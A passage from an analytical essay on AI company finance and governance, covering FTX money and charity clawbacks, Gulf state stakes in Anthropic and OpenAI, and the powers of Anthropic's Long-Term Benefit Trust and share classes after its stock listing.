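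A charity that receives a grant normally gives the donor nothing that creditors could sell, however much good it does with the money. So if the donor was insolvent, the charity may have to repay the grant even though it acted in good faith. The Bankruptcy Code protects many ordinary gifts by individuals, such as regular donations to a church, but not gifts by companies.

Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation funded many AI safety and effective altruism groups in 2022. Easton testified that some of the customers' money went to charity foundations, according to the Mendoza College of Business, where he teaches. Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay the liquidators about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and in 2023 the liquidators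 asked the court for power to demand its records. Soon after the collapse, without waiting for a claim, Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required.

A charity that has already spent its FTX grant on salaries must repay it from other donors' gifts, so people who had nothing to do with FTX end up compensating its customers. Most customers were due to receive more than 100 percent of their claims, which could make pursuing charities for money seem unfair, but those who had held bitcoin were still far worse off than if FTX had kept it for them.

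### Whether it is wrong to take the money

The law decides who must repay, but a recipient may have acted wrongly even if it owes nothing. One argument is that Anthropic was complicit in the theft:

1. Bankman-Fried took his customers' money without permission.
2. Anthropic accepted about $500 million of it.
3. Anyone who accepts stolen money shares in the theft.
4. Therefore Anthropic shared in the theft.

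The third premise is too strong. It would make every shopkeeper who unknowingly accepts a stolen banknote a thief. It is plausible only if the recipient knows the money is stolen or has good reason to suspect it, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic did in 2021. Amodei's doubts complicate this a little, but a person can seem reckless or untrustworthy without seeming to be stealing from his customers. Under the corrected premise, anyone who took more of the money or helped to hide it after November 2022 would have done wrong, but Anthropic would not have done wrong by issuing shares a year earlier.

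Another objection is that accepting a funder's money makes the funder look respectable, which helps them deceive others. This objection applies as soon as a recipient has serious doubts about the funder's character, even if the money isn't stolen. Keeping Bankman-Fried off the board didn't address it, because Anthropic still publicly named him as the leader of its funding round. Anthropic probably added little to his reputation, since it had about 40 employees and he was already famous. The charities he funded very likely helped him more, because they supported his claim to be making money in order to give it away. Since the collapse, he has also cited Anthropic's success as evidence that FTX could have repaid its customers, which Anthropic can hardly prevent.

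The victims' claim is stronger. People whose property is stolen keep a moral claim to it when it changes hands. This requires nothing of an honest recipient before anyone suspects the theft. A recipient with real doubts about where a grant came from should probably not spend it until those doubts are resolved, since unspent money is easy to return. Once the theft is known, a charity should normally return whatever it still has, as the Alignment Research Center decided to do. It is less clear how much it should repay of what it has already spent, especially if repayment would force it to close.

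Anthropic had also spent money, but FTX's estate held shares in exchange, and selling them returned more to creditors than Bankman-Fried had taken to buy them. That seems to cover most of what Anthropic could have owed. Customers can still complain that he forced them into an investment they had not chosen, but that complaint is against him. The enormous gain since 2024 went to investors who bought the shares fairly.

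Some would argue that good use redeems bad money, since a safer AI company might use it to prevent a catastrophe. This argument contains two claims. The first is that good results excuse the theft, which the courts rightly rejected because the customers had never agreed to take the risk. The second is that a recipient may accept or keep doubtful money because it will do more good with it than anyone else would.

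Before anyone suspects fraud, the second claim isn't needed, because accepting the money is innocent anyway. Once there is suspicion, the claim is dangerous, because the people who estimate how much good the money will do have a conflict of interest: they want the money. The more important they think their mission is, the more easily they can justify not asking questions. After the fraud is discovered, the claim would let almost any worthy charity keep stolen money at the expense of victims who may urgently need it.

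In 2021, nobody knew whether Anthropic would succeed. Someone who thinks its success justified taking the money would have to say the same about money that went to a company that failed, if that company's prospects had looked equally good at the start.

### Checks on the source of funds

The investor named in Anthropic's sale documents was Alameda's venture arm, so Anthropic could have asked how a trading firm had obtained $500 million and requested its accounts. But this would probably not have exposed the fraud. Alameda's net assets exceeded $40 billion in late 2021, so even accurate accounts might have looked excellent, and Alameda was willing to falsify them. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to send a lender a false balance sheet, and Singh testified that he was told to falsify FTX's revenue figures. FTX's auditors and professional investors such as Sequoia Capital had more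 reason than Anthropic to examine the exchange, and they also missed the fraud.

Questions about how the companies worked might have been more useful. Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and its largest customer, Alameda, which had a clear motive to borrow from the exchange's deposits. He testified that FTX had no chief risk officer or dedicated risk team. A recipient could have asked who outside his control confirmed that customers' deposits were still there. It might even have looked at how customers made deposits, since some went to Alameda's account. None of this would have proved theft, but an evasive answer would have been a good reason to wait before taking the money.

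Former colleagues were another source of information about Sam Bankman-Fried. Several early employees left Alameda in 2018 after disputes with him over how he ran it, and *Time* reported in 2023 that some had warned leading effective altruists about him. People who shared his beliefs may have given him the benefit of the doubt because of them, but caring about AI safety is not evidence that someone is honest with customers' money.

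The check works better if the people making it do not need the money. A board could let an outside firm, or directors with no part in fundraising, decide whether to accept an investor. Such independence would have mattered for Anthropic in 2021, when a refusal would have meant finding most of its capital elsewhere. Small charities cannot investigate a billionaire's companies for every grant, but they can ask which company is paying and share the cost of inquiries with other recipients. If they can afford to, they can also hold back part of a large gift from a new donor until the two-year recovery period has passed.

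## Gulf state investment in Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike Bankman-Fried, who had no right to the money he put into Anthropic, the Gulf monarchies that have since invested in Anthropic and OpenAI openly used their own. But these governments are authoritarian, and both companies have argued that democracies should lead in AI. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in 2024 that AI-powered authoritarianism seemed "too terrible to contemplate". A company that hopes for more money from such a government has a financial reason to go easy on it.

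Accepting Gulf money does not directly contradict Anthropic's mission, because the company's certificate of incorporation does not mention democracy. A director could therefore decide in good faith that Emirati money serves the mission. Accepting it is harder to reconcile with Amodei's view that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

### From excluding Saudi Arabia to seeking Gulf capital

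When FTX's liquidators were selling their Anthropic shares in early 2024, Anthropic's founders had the right to reject buyers. Anthropic ruled out Saudi money because of national security concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. But an Abu Dhabi state company became the largest buyer. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic was not yet taking Gulf money itself.

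In a Slack message obtained by *Wired*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to 20 July 2025. Amodei thought the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he admitted this would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside". But he considered "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle for running a business.

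Six weeks later, QIA (2025), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, announced that it had invested. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, followed in February 2026:

| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Gulf state investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, as one of five co-leads, and QIA |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX and QIA |

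Anthropic's list of significant investors for May leaves out QIA, but Zawya reports that QIA took part. The announcements do not include the amount either fund paid.

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* called the memo a major reversal. Anthropic did change its mind about raising money in the Gulf, but its February and May announcements name no Saudi state fund, so it may still be excluding Saudi Arabia. It is not clear why national security would rule out Saudi Arabia but not the UAE, whose largest trading partner is China.

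### MGX and its chairman

Abu Dhabi launched MGX in March 2024 to invest in AI, with an eventual target of $100 billion in assets. Its founders include the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and G42, the UAE's leading AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42.

The chairman's government post matters because a security service is an obvious customer for advanced AI. In 2020 Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked Tahnoun and G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government reportedly used for surveillance. A former G42 engineer told *Wired* that AI had searched all the app's calls and messages for activity the government considered suspicious. The campaign group Freedom House gives the UAE 18 out of 100 for political and civil freedom. The US State Department's report for 2024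 cites credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and the repression of people living abroad.

The UAE's ties to China raise a separate concern. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that G42 told visiting researchers in late 2024 that it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and scrapped Chinese equipment worth up to $2 billion. But Bloomberg had reported that the stakes went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoun oversees.

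MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and Musk's xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). With shares in all three, it would gain from rapid growth across the industry, so it has less reason to welcome the kind of slowdown Anthropic says it favours, which would apply to every developer.

MGX bought more Anthropic shares in the November 2026 stock listing. By then it had a paper gain of about $20 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*). Its stake must be worth more than that gain, so it owns more than 1 percent of the company, though probably not much more. Anthropic was worth less than twice its May valuation at the listing. To gain $20 billion on shares from the May round alone, MGX would have had to invest more than $20 billion, almost a third of a round it did not lead.

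### The memo's argument

Amodei's case for taking the money can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Staying at the frontier of AI serves Anthropic's mission.
2. Gulf capital makes it much easier to stay there.
3. A narrow financial stake gives the investor no control.
4. The benefit outweighs the harm of enriching authoritarian rulers.
5. Therefore Anthropic should accept the investment.

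People who think another well-funded competitor mainly speeds up the race will reject the first premise, and they would object to money from a Canadian pension fund for the same reason. People who accept it usually argue that a company needs the most capable models to study their dangers, and that governments listen more to a leading developer. That may be right, but it doesn't limit whose money is acceptable, so the limit has to come from the other three premises.

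The second premise was more convincing in July 2025 than it is now. Anthropic could not have known then that it would raise $108 billion in three rounds over the next ten months. Anthropic (2026) named 37 investors in the February round besides Microsoft and Nvidia, and only two were Gulf state funds. The main investors in the May round were American firms such as Sequoia Capital. Anthropic could probably have filled these rounds without the Gulf, perhaps at a slightly lower price. The shortage Amodei predicted did not arrive. That does not make his prediction unreasonable, but it weakens the case for taking Gulf money again in May 2026.

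The third premise is probably true but too weak to support the argument. Amodei conceded that the investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic. An investor can have influence without control, as Microsoft did over OpenAI in November 2023 without holding a single vote. The argument works only if the influence is too small to distort Anthropic's decisions. Amodei might well believe that it is, but this is a prediction about his own judgment, which he is poorly placed to check.

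On the fourth premise, the investment does directly enrich the rulers, but only slightly compared with what they already have. Tahnoun reportedly oversees about $1.5 trillion of state wealth, so a gain of $20 billion adds a little over 1 percent. If Anthropic had refused the investment, some of that gain would have come from other investments. The UAE may value the standing that comes with ownership more than the money. It wants AI to provide a fifth of its non-oil economic output by 2031, and being among the owners of the leading American AI companies helps it obtain chips, partners and political goodwill in Washington.

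Some American officials and experts see the UAE as a "swing state" that might side with either the United States or China in AI, and argue that access to American technology gives it a reason to choose the United States. CSIS considered this plausible but advised caution because the UAE might be hedging between the two. If the argument is right, it supports accepting Emirati investment as a matter of American foreign policy, but Anthropic would still need safeguards to protect its judgment from the investor.

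### The charge of hypocrisy

Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi already owned part of the company, and MGX joined the $65 billion round the same month. The Intercept called this a double standard in its June article. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the publication that the Emirati stake made Anthropic's arguments look more like "a cynical policy position" than a sincere objection to authoritarian government. Anthropic declined to comment.

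The two positions are logically compatible. Anthropic's paper is about which governments have the most capable AI, and a shareholder with 1 or 2 percent does not receive a copy of the model. The Intercept acknowledged that the stake was probably small and its influence limited. There is also some evidence that Anthropic acts independently of its Gulf investors. The National reported that in 2025 Anthropic defended strict limits on chip exports, against the wishes of Nvidia and Microsoft. Emirati officials had complained to the CSIS group about how the United States applied such limits to their country.

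The paper's focus on China is harder to interpret. China is by far the strongest competitor to the United States in AI, so a paper on the subject would naturally concentrate on it, but a company that had become reluctant to offend Abu Dhabi would probably write the same paper. Criticism that a company decides not to publish leaves no trace, so even honest people inside the company would find this kind of influence difficult to detect.

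The likely accusations of hypocrisy are a more serious problem than Amodei suggested in the memo, where he dismissed them as a "Comms Headache" caused by "very stupid" commentators. Anthropic tries to persuade governments to restrict what authoritarian states can buy, and its arguments are less persuasive if officials suspect that it makes exceptions for its shareholders. It could reduce this suspicion with almost no downside by naming its Gulf investors in its papers on these restrictions, much as Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties when it funded OpenAI.

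The Intercept also found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems for staff to use Claude. The records do not show what anyone used it for, and most companies use such tools for ordinary office work. But sales to a company with G42's history deserve at least as much scrutiny as MGX's shares, because a customer gets to use the technology.

### Whether it matters that rivals would take the money

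Anthropic's competitors have also taken Gulf money. Fortune (2026) reports that Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026. Qatari and Omani state funds had invested in xAI in 2024, and MGX has invested in OpenAI repeatedly. One argument for Anthropic accepting Gulf money is that if it had refused, Gulf rulers would have become just as rich from AI and less careful companies would have had more to spend.

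One objection is that this reasoning would excuse almost anything. A company could justify selling software for tracking dissidents by saying that a competitor would otherwise sell it. Most people would still think the company had done wrong, even if the dissidents were no worse off.

The argument still has some force when the only objection is that a ruler will get richer, because refusing his money achieves little if he can buy similar shares elsewhere. It is much weaker when the company itself would take part in the harm. Buying shares in Anthropic does not help anyone track dissidents, so the investment is closer to the first case than critics sometimes acknowledge.

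But the argument that the money would otherwise have gone to a rival does not address the conflict of interest. If MGX had put Anthropic's share of the money into OpenAI, it would have gained influence at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, so the investment would not have damaged Anthropic's judgment. The money also might not have gone to a rival, because MGX was already buying shares in several AI developers rather than choosing between them.

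### What a purely financial stake can exclude

An investment is purely financial, or passive, if the investor can share in the profits but has no say in how the company is run. A contract can achieve most of this, but some kinds of influence lie outside any contract:

| Source of influence | What a contract can do | What is known about MGX and QIA at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Provide shares without votes | Their class of share before the listing is not public |
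| Board seats | Withhold seats and observers | The funding announcements mention none for either fund |
| Information | Limit it to financial results | The terms are not public |
| Future funding | Very little | QIA joined three rounds; MGX joined two and bought more at the listing |
| Data centre location | Keep it out of the investment terms | Anthropic's May announcement names no Gulf computing supplier |

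Anthropic issued Class N shares, which carry almost no voting rights, largely to strategic partners, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It is unclear whether MGX holds any. The Class A shares that MGX bought in the public listing carry one vote each, but they give it little voting power. All Class A holders together have 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters, Financial Express (2026) reports, so an investor with 2 percent of that class would have about 1 percent of the total.

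Limits on information matter more for MGX than for an ordinary fund because it owns shares in competing developers and its chairman runs a national security apparatus. Sales figures would have some commercial use to Anthropic's rivals. Details of how Anthropic trains or protects its models would be far more sensitive, and a passive investor does not need them. Anthropic is now a listed company and must publish its main financial results, so there is less reason to give any investor private access.

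The soft power that Amodei described most likely comes from the hope of future investment. Executives who expect to raise money again next year already know which public statements would annoy an investor, so the investor doesn't need to threaten them. This pressure was probably strongest between the memo and the listing, when Anthropic held three large funding rounds in quick succession. It should be weaker now that Anthropic has plenty of cash and can sell shares on the stock market.

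### US government review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can examine any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Under the regulation's definition, quoted by Compute Law Blog, even a minority investor has control if it has the power to decide important matters through votes, board seats, contracts or informal arrangements. CFIUS can also review certain stakes that don't give control of companies with sensitive technology, mainly when they come with board rights, access to technical information or a part in important decisions.

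A truly passive stake in Anthropic would avoid both tests and fit the Trump administration's policy. A 2025 presidential memorandum welcomed sovereign wealth funds as passive investors in advanced businesses, provided they received neither technical information nor governance rights, according to ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have announced a review of the MGX or QIA stakes, but CFIUS normally keeps its cases confidential, so there may have been one.

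A CFIUS review would have done little to resolve the conflict of interest. The committee examines whether a foreign government could control a company or obtain its secrets. It has no reason to object if executives soften their criticism of an investor they hope will invest again.

### OpenAI's data centres in the Gulf

OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi go further than Anthropic's. MGX invested in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion in 2025, and Fitzgerald reports that it co-led the $122 billion round of 2026. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had made five follow-on investments in OpenAI by November 2026. MGX was also one of the first four equity funders of Stargate, a project to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI in the United States. Stargate has since expanded abroad, with a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi.

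Abu Dhabi's government is therefore a shareholder in OpenAI, a funder of its data centres and the authority in charge of the land and electricity at one of its sites. OpenAI could raise money elsewhere, but it cannot move that data centre, so in a dispute with the government it could lose computing capacity that its customers were using. The government would have this leverage even if MGX's shares carried no rights.

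A data centre abroad also creates security risks that a shareholding does not. CSIS warned that people can use AI chips remotely, so a host country could divert computing power without moving hardware. Storing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in a foreign data centre gives thieves another place to steal them from. The CSIS group toured one G42 site in the UAE and found no evidence against the company's claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards, but doubted those standards would be enough against government hackers as AI improves.

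OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety and security decisions should help here, because where to keep a frontier model's weights is plainly a security question. But whether to build in Abu Dhabi at all looks more like a commercial question, so the directors could decide to build there with MGX's money in mind and then have to manage the security risk under the stricter rule.

At least one OpenAI director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, also has a business link to MGX. His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, helped launch an AI data centre fund in 2024 in which MGX is a partner, and later joined MGX in a deal to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Nothing public suggests that this has influenced OpenAI's decisions in the Gulf, but Ogunlesi has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with MGX. He could recuse himself from decisions about Abu Dhabi without leaving the board short of members.

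## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after its stock listing

Contracts can keep an investor such as MGX out of Anthropic's boardroom, but someone still has to choose the directors. At OpenAI, a charity chooses them. Anthropic gave most of that power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic listed its stock in November 2026, it also gave its seven co-founders a special share that outvotes all other shareholders combined on most matters. Each co-founder owns roughly $20 billion of Anthropic stock.

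### The design of 2023

An ordinary company's shareholders can elect, remove and sue its directors. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that these rights push directors towards profit. The directors of a public benefit corporation may also weigh the public's interests, but they do not answer to the public. Anthropic wanted people with no financial stake in the company to choose most of its directors.

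The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means its trustees manage property to achieve an aim rather than for named beneficiaries, as trustees usually do. Like Anthropic, the LTBT aims to pursue the public benefit named in the company's charter while balancing it against investors' returns. Its main property is Anthropic's Class T stock, now a single share, which lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors but gives them no claim on profits.

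Anthropic introduced the trust's power to elect directors in stages. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two and then three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the plan, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic wanted time to correct an experimental design, and thought that a young company works best with few people to consult.

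The board later grew to seven members. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its other three appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps.

That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors. Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest in it, so the three directors chosen by others could prevail with his casting vote.

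### What the trustees can do about a dangerous decision

The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. The board can dismiss him, so trustees who wanted a new chief executive would have to persuade four of the seven directors or replace directors until four agreed.

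The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they think a new model is too dangerous to release and the executives disagree, they can ask for information and give advice. If that fails, they can press their appointees on the board to intervene, and replace them if they refuse. By then the model might have been on sale for weeks. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

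Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on long-range questions, such as whether executives have good reasons to test future models carefully, and did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. This is a sensible use of a part-time body, but it leaves the directors, rather than the trustees, to guard against a rushed launch.

Trustees also need to know what the company is doing. By agreement, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major steps, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. These rights are fairly broad on paper, but trustees can only request a document if they have some reason to think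 it exists. OpenAI's old board had far more power and still did not hear about ChatGPT before its release.

An outside review would reduce this dependence on the company. According to *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, the trust has the right to request external review of Anthropic's risk reports, though the post is a weak source for the exact terms.

Few parties can make the trustees do their duty. Morley and colleagues wrote that the company could enforce the trust, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. Both have a financial interest in how the trustees act. Morley and colleagues did not list members of the public, whom the trust exists to benefit, among those who could enforce it.

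### The trustees and their other jobs

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now elect their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, which the trust's lawyers presented as a form of accountability because trustees regularly have to decide whether to keep a colleague. Short terms also make it easy to drop an awkward trustee without giving a reason.

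Four of the five places were filled when Anthropic published its filing in October 2026:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was one of the first trustees.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined on 21 October, five days before the filing.

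Jason Matheny, another of the first trustees, left in December 2023. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), he wanted to avoid conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he ran. This was a good reason to leave, because a think tank that advises the government on AI has a duty to give impartial advice, and its head could not easily do that while choosing an AI company's directors.

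Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's departure is more troubling. He became a trustee in January 2026, and Social Science Space (2026) reported that by August he had left the trust to join Anthropic. The company made him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, is plainly qualified for the job, and nothing suggests that the prospect of it affected his work as a trustee.

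A trustee who might want a well-paid job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even if he owns no shares. The trust's rule against financial interests might not cover this, since he has no stake until he accepts the job. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it said he had stepped down as a trustee to take the job, but not when the talks had begun or whether he had withdrawn from the trust's work during them. The usual remedy is a waiting period. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave the trust would give them one less reason to please the company, though it would also lose the company a few good recruits.

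The current trustees' expertise also does not quite match the trust's purpose. Anthropic says the trust should include people with AI safety expertise, and one of the first trustees was the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. None of the four current trustees is known mainly for AI safety work. Mowshowitz concluded from the 2026 filing that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This may be less of a problem than it seems, because choosing directors depends more on judging people than on understanding neural networks. It matters more when trustees have to judge whether the company's technical reassurances are convincing.

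### Five classes of stock

Before the listing, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give its founders some, to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. The result appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which sets out five classes:

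| Anthropic's stock | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, founders, staff and most investors | One per share; 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| Class F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
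| Class N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

The general vote covers matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. The weight of the Class F share adjusts automatically, so Founder LLC would still have 50.1 percent of that vote if Anthropic issued a billion new Class A shares.

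Many technology companies have a class of shares with extra votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because the founders hold the controlling votes as a group, so Dario Amodei cannot use them alone, and because a separate body chooses most of the board.

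The seats on the board also changed hands. Combining loops's description of the old charter with the Associated Press's account of the new one on Boston 25 News gives this comparison:

| Who chooses the director | Seats before the listing | Seats after it |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | 0 | 1 |
| Holders of ordinary shares, now dominated by Founder LLC | 2 | 3 |
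| Investors with preferred shares | 1 | 0 |

Reuters simply counted four directors for the trust. Both counts are right, but the committee's consent makes a large difference to the fourth.

### Who wins three votes

The trust now elects three directors on its own. Only the Class T share counts in votes to elect or remove them, so the trustees could remove one even if every founder and public shareholder objected. The trust also nominates a fourth director, but the nominating committee must agree before anyone can appoint or remove that person. The Associated Press reported that the founders were expected to control the committee.

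The trust can therefore fill three of the seven seats on its own, and the founders can fill another three. Neither side can choose the seventh director alone, and that director may decide any question on which the other six split evenly. If the two sides cannot agree on someone, the seat may stay empty. If the new charter keeps the old rule on ties, an empty seat would favour the founders, because Dario Amodei would again have the casting vote.

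The founders should easily win the second kind of vote, the election of one of the other three directors. Founder LLC has 50.1 percent of the vote. Each of the seven founders also has about 1.6 percent through personal Class A shares, according to Financial Express, or about 11 percent in total. Even if every outside shareholder opposed the founders' candidate, the candidate would win by roughly 61 percent to 39.

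Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of them normally decide how it votes. If those four backed a candidate whom the other three and every outside shareholder opposed, the candidate would still win, with about 56 percent. Public shareholders decide these elections only when no majority of founders can agree. The Class F votes then generally follow the split among Class A holders, so a candidate with 60 percent of the Class A votes would get about 60 percent of the whole.

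The third vote, on changing the trust's own powers, is the hardest to judge. The original design allowed three ways to change them. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree on one with the directors. Finally, a "failsafe" let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic wanted the required majority to rise as the trust gained power, because the stakes would be higher and there would be less need to experiment.

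According to Longterm Wiki, abolishing the trust required 75 percent of the vote until November 2025, though an alternative route depended on the founders and holders of preferred stock. The 75 percent excluded non-voting preferred stock, so investors without votes could not help to abolish the trust. Reports put the later threshold at 85 percent, which meant that holders of just over 15 percent of the votes could block abolition, down from just over 25 percent.

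The 85 percent figure predates the listing and may no longer apply. In the charter of September 2026, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. Even converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After reading the filing of October 2026, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The employees' role probably comes from the Class E stock, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as carrying a vote on specified protections.

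The founders apparently cannot amend the terms of the Class T share alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that the share has its own conditions for amendment, separate from the general vote in which the founders have 50.1 percent. Outside investors would probably need the founders' support under either rule. The founders personally own about 22 percent of Anthropic's Class A stock, enough to block a vote requiring 85 percent of that class.

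If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust, and both groups have a great deal of money in the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to reverse their board's decision. Anthropic's employees and founders would have a legal mechanism for doing something similar. They might also use it to protect the mission, since many of them joined Anthropic because of its concern about safety, and the founders would at least have to persuade their own staff.

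### A founder on the nominating committee

Stock exchanges usually require the directors who pick board candidates to be independent of management. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, exempts "controlled companies", where one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects a majority of its board. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee, as Reuters reported in The Standard.

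Because the trust controls the board, a founder can sit on the committee that can block one of the trust's directors. The exemption that permits this exists because a controlling shareholder can be expected to look after its own interests, which makes sense if that shareholder wants a say on the committee. Here the trust is the controlling shareholder, but the seat went to an executive whom the trust is supposed to help supervise.

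Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. She knows the company as well as anyone and could give the committee useful advice about candidates. But she has a personal interest in the choice of the seventh director, because that director could cast the deciding vote on her job or her brother's. She could keep her place and recuse herself from that one decision. This would be easy and ordinary, and it would leave the trust's fourth seat closer to what Anthropic promised in 2023.

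Anthropic has not used the exemption for every committee. Financial Express reported that its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors. Its safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both directors chosen by the trust, so the founders did not choose the directors with the most specific responsibility for safety.

### What the trust's directors own

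The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose do. Just before the listing, Hastings and Liddell each held 9,410 restricted stock units, a kind of pay that turns into shares over time. Narasimhan held 176,050 shares, mostly through a company he controls. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, Narasimhan's holding would be worth roughly $15 million and the other two less than $1 million each.

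In 2023, Anthropic wrote that ordinary companies neglect the public partly because paying directors in stock helps align their incentives with stockholders' financial interests. It then paid the trust's directors partly in stock too, although cash would have avoided the problem. The sums are probably too small to influence a billionaire like Hastings, and Delaware law would not treat them as a conflict when directors balance profit against the mission. Still, Narasimhan sits on the safety and risk committee, and a delay that lowered the share price by 10 percent would cost him about $1.5 million.

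Two of the three also considered buying more. Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares in the offering, more than three times the value of the shares he already held. A donor-advised fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million. Neither expression of interest was binding.

Hastings could not spend the fund's money on himself, but he presumably cares about the causes it supports, and it would have more to give them if Anthropic's shares rose. Reid Hoffman's foundation put him in a similar position on OpenAI's board in 2019. A $300 million purchase would be over 300 times the value of Hastings's own shares. Because he is the lead independent director, other directors might turn to him in a dispute with the founders, so it would have been better for the fund to buy something else.

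Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected to the board before the listing, has no shares in her own name, but she is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic stock. Her interest in the share price is obvious, and the old structure openly gave investors a seat to represent that interest. An investor's financial interest is easier to allow for when the investor holds a seat meant for investors than when they hold one meant to protect the mission.

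### Whether giving away 80 percent removes the conflict

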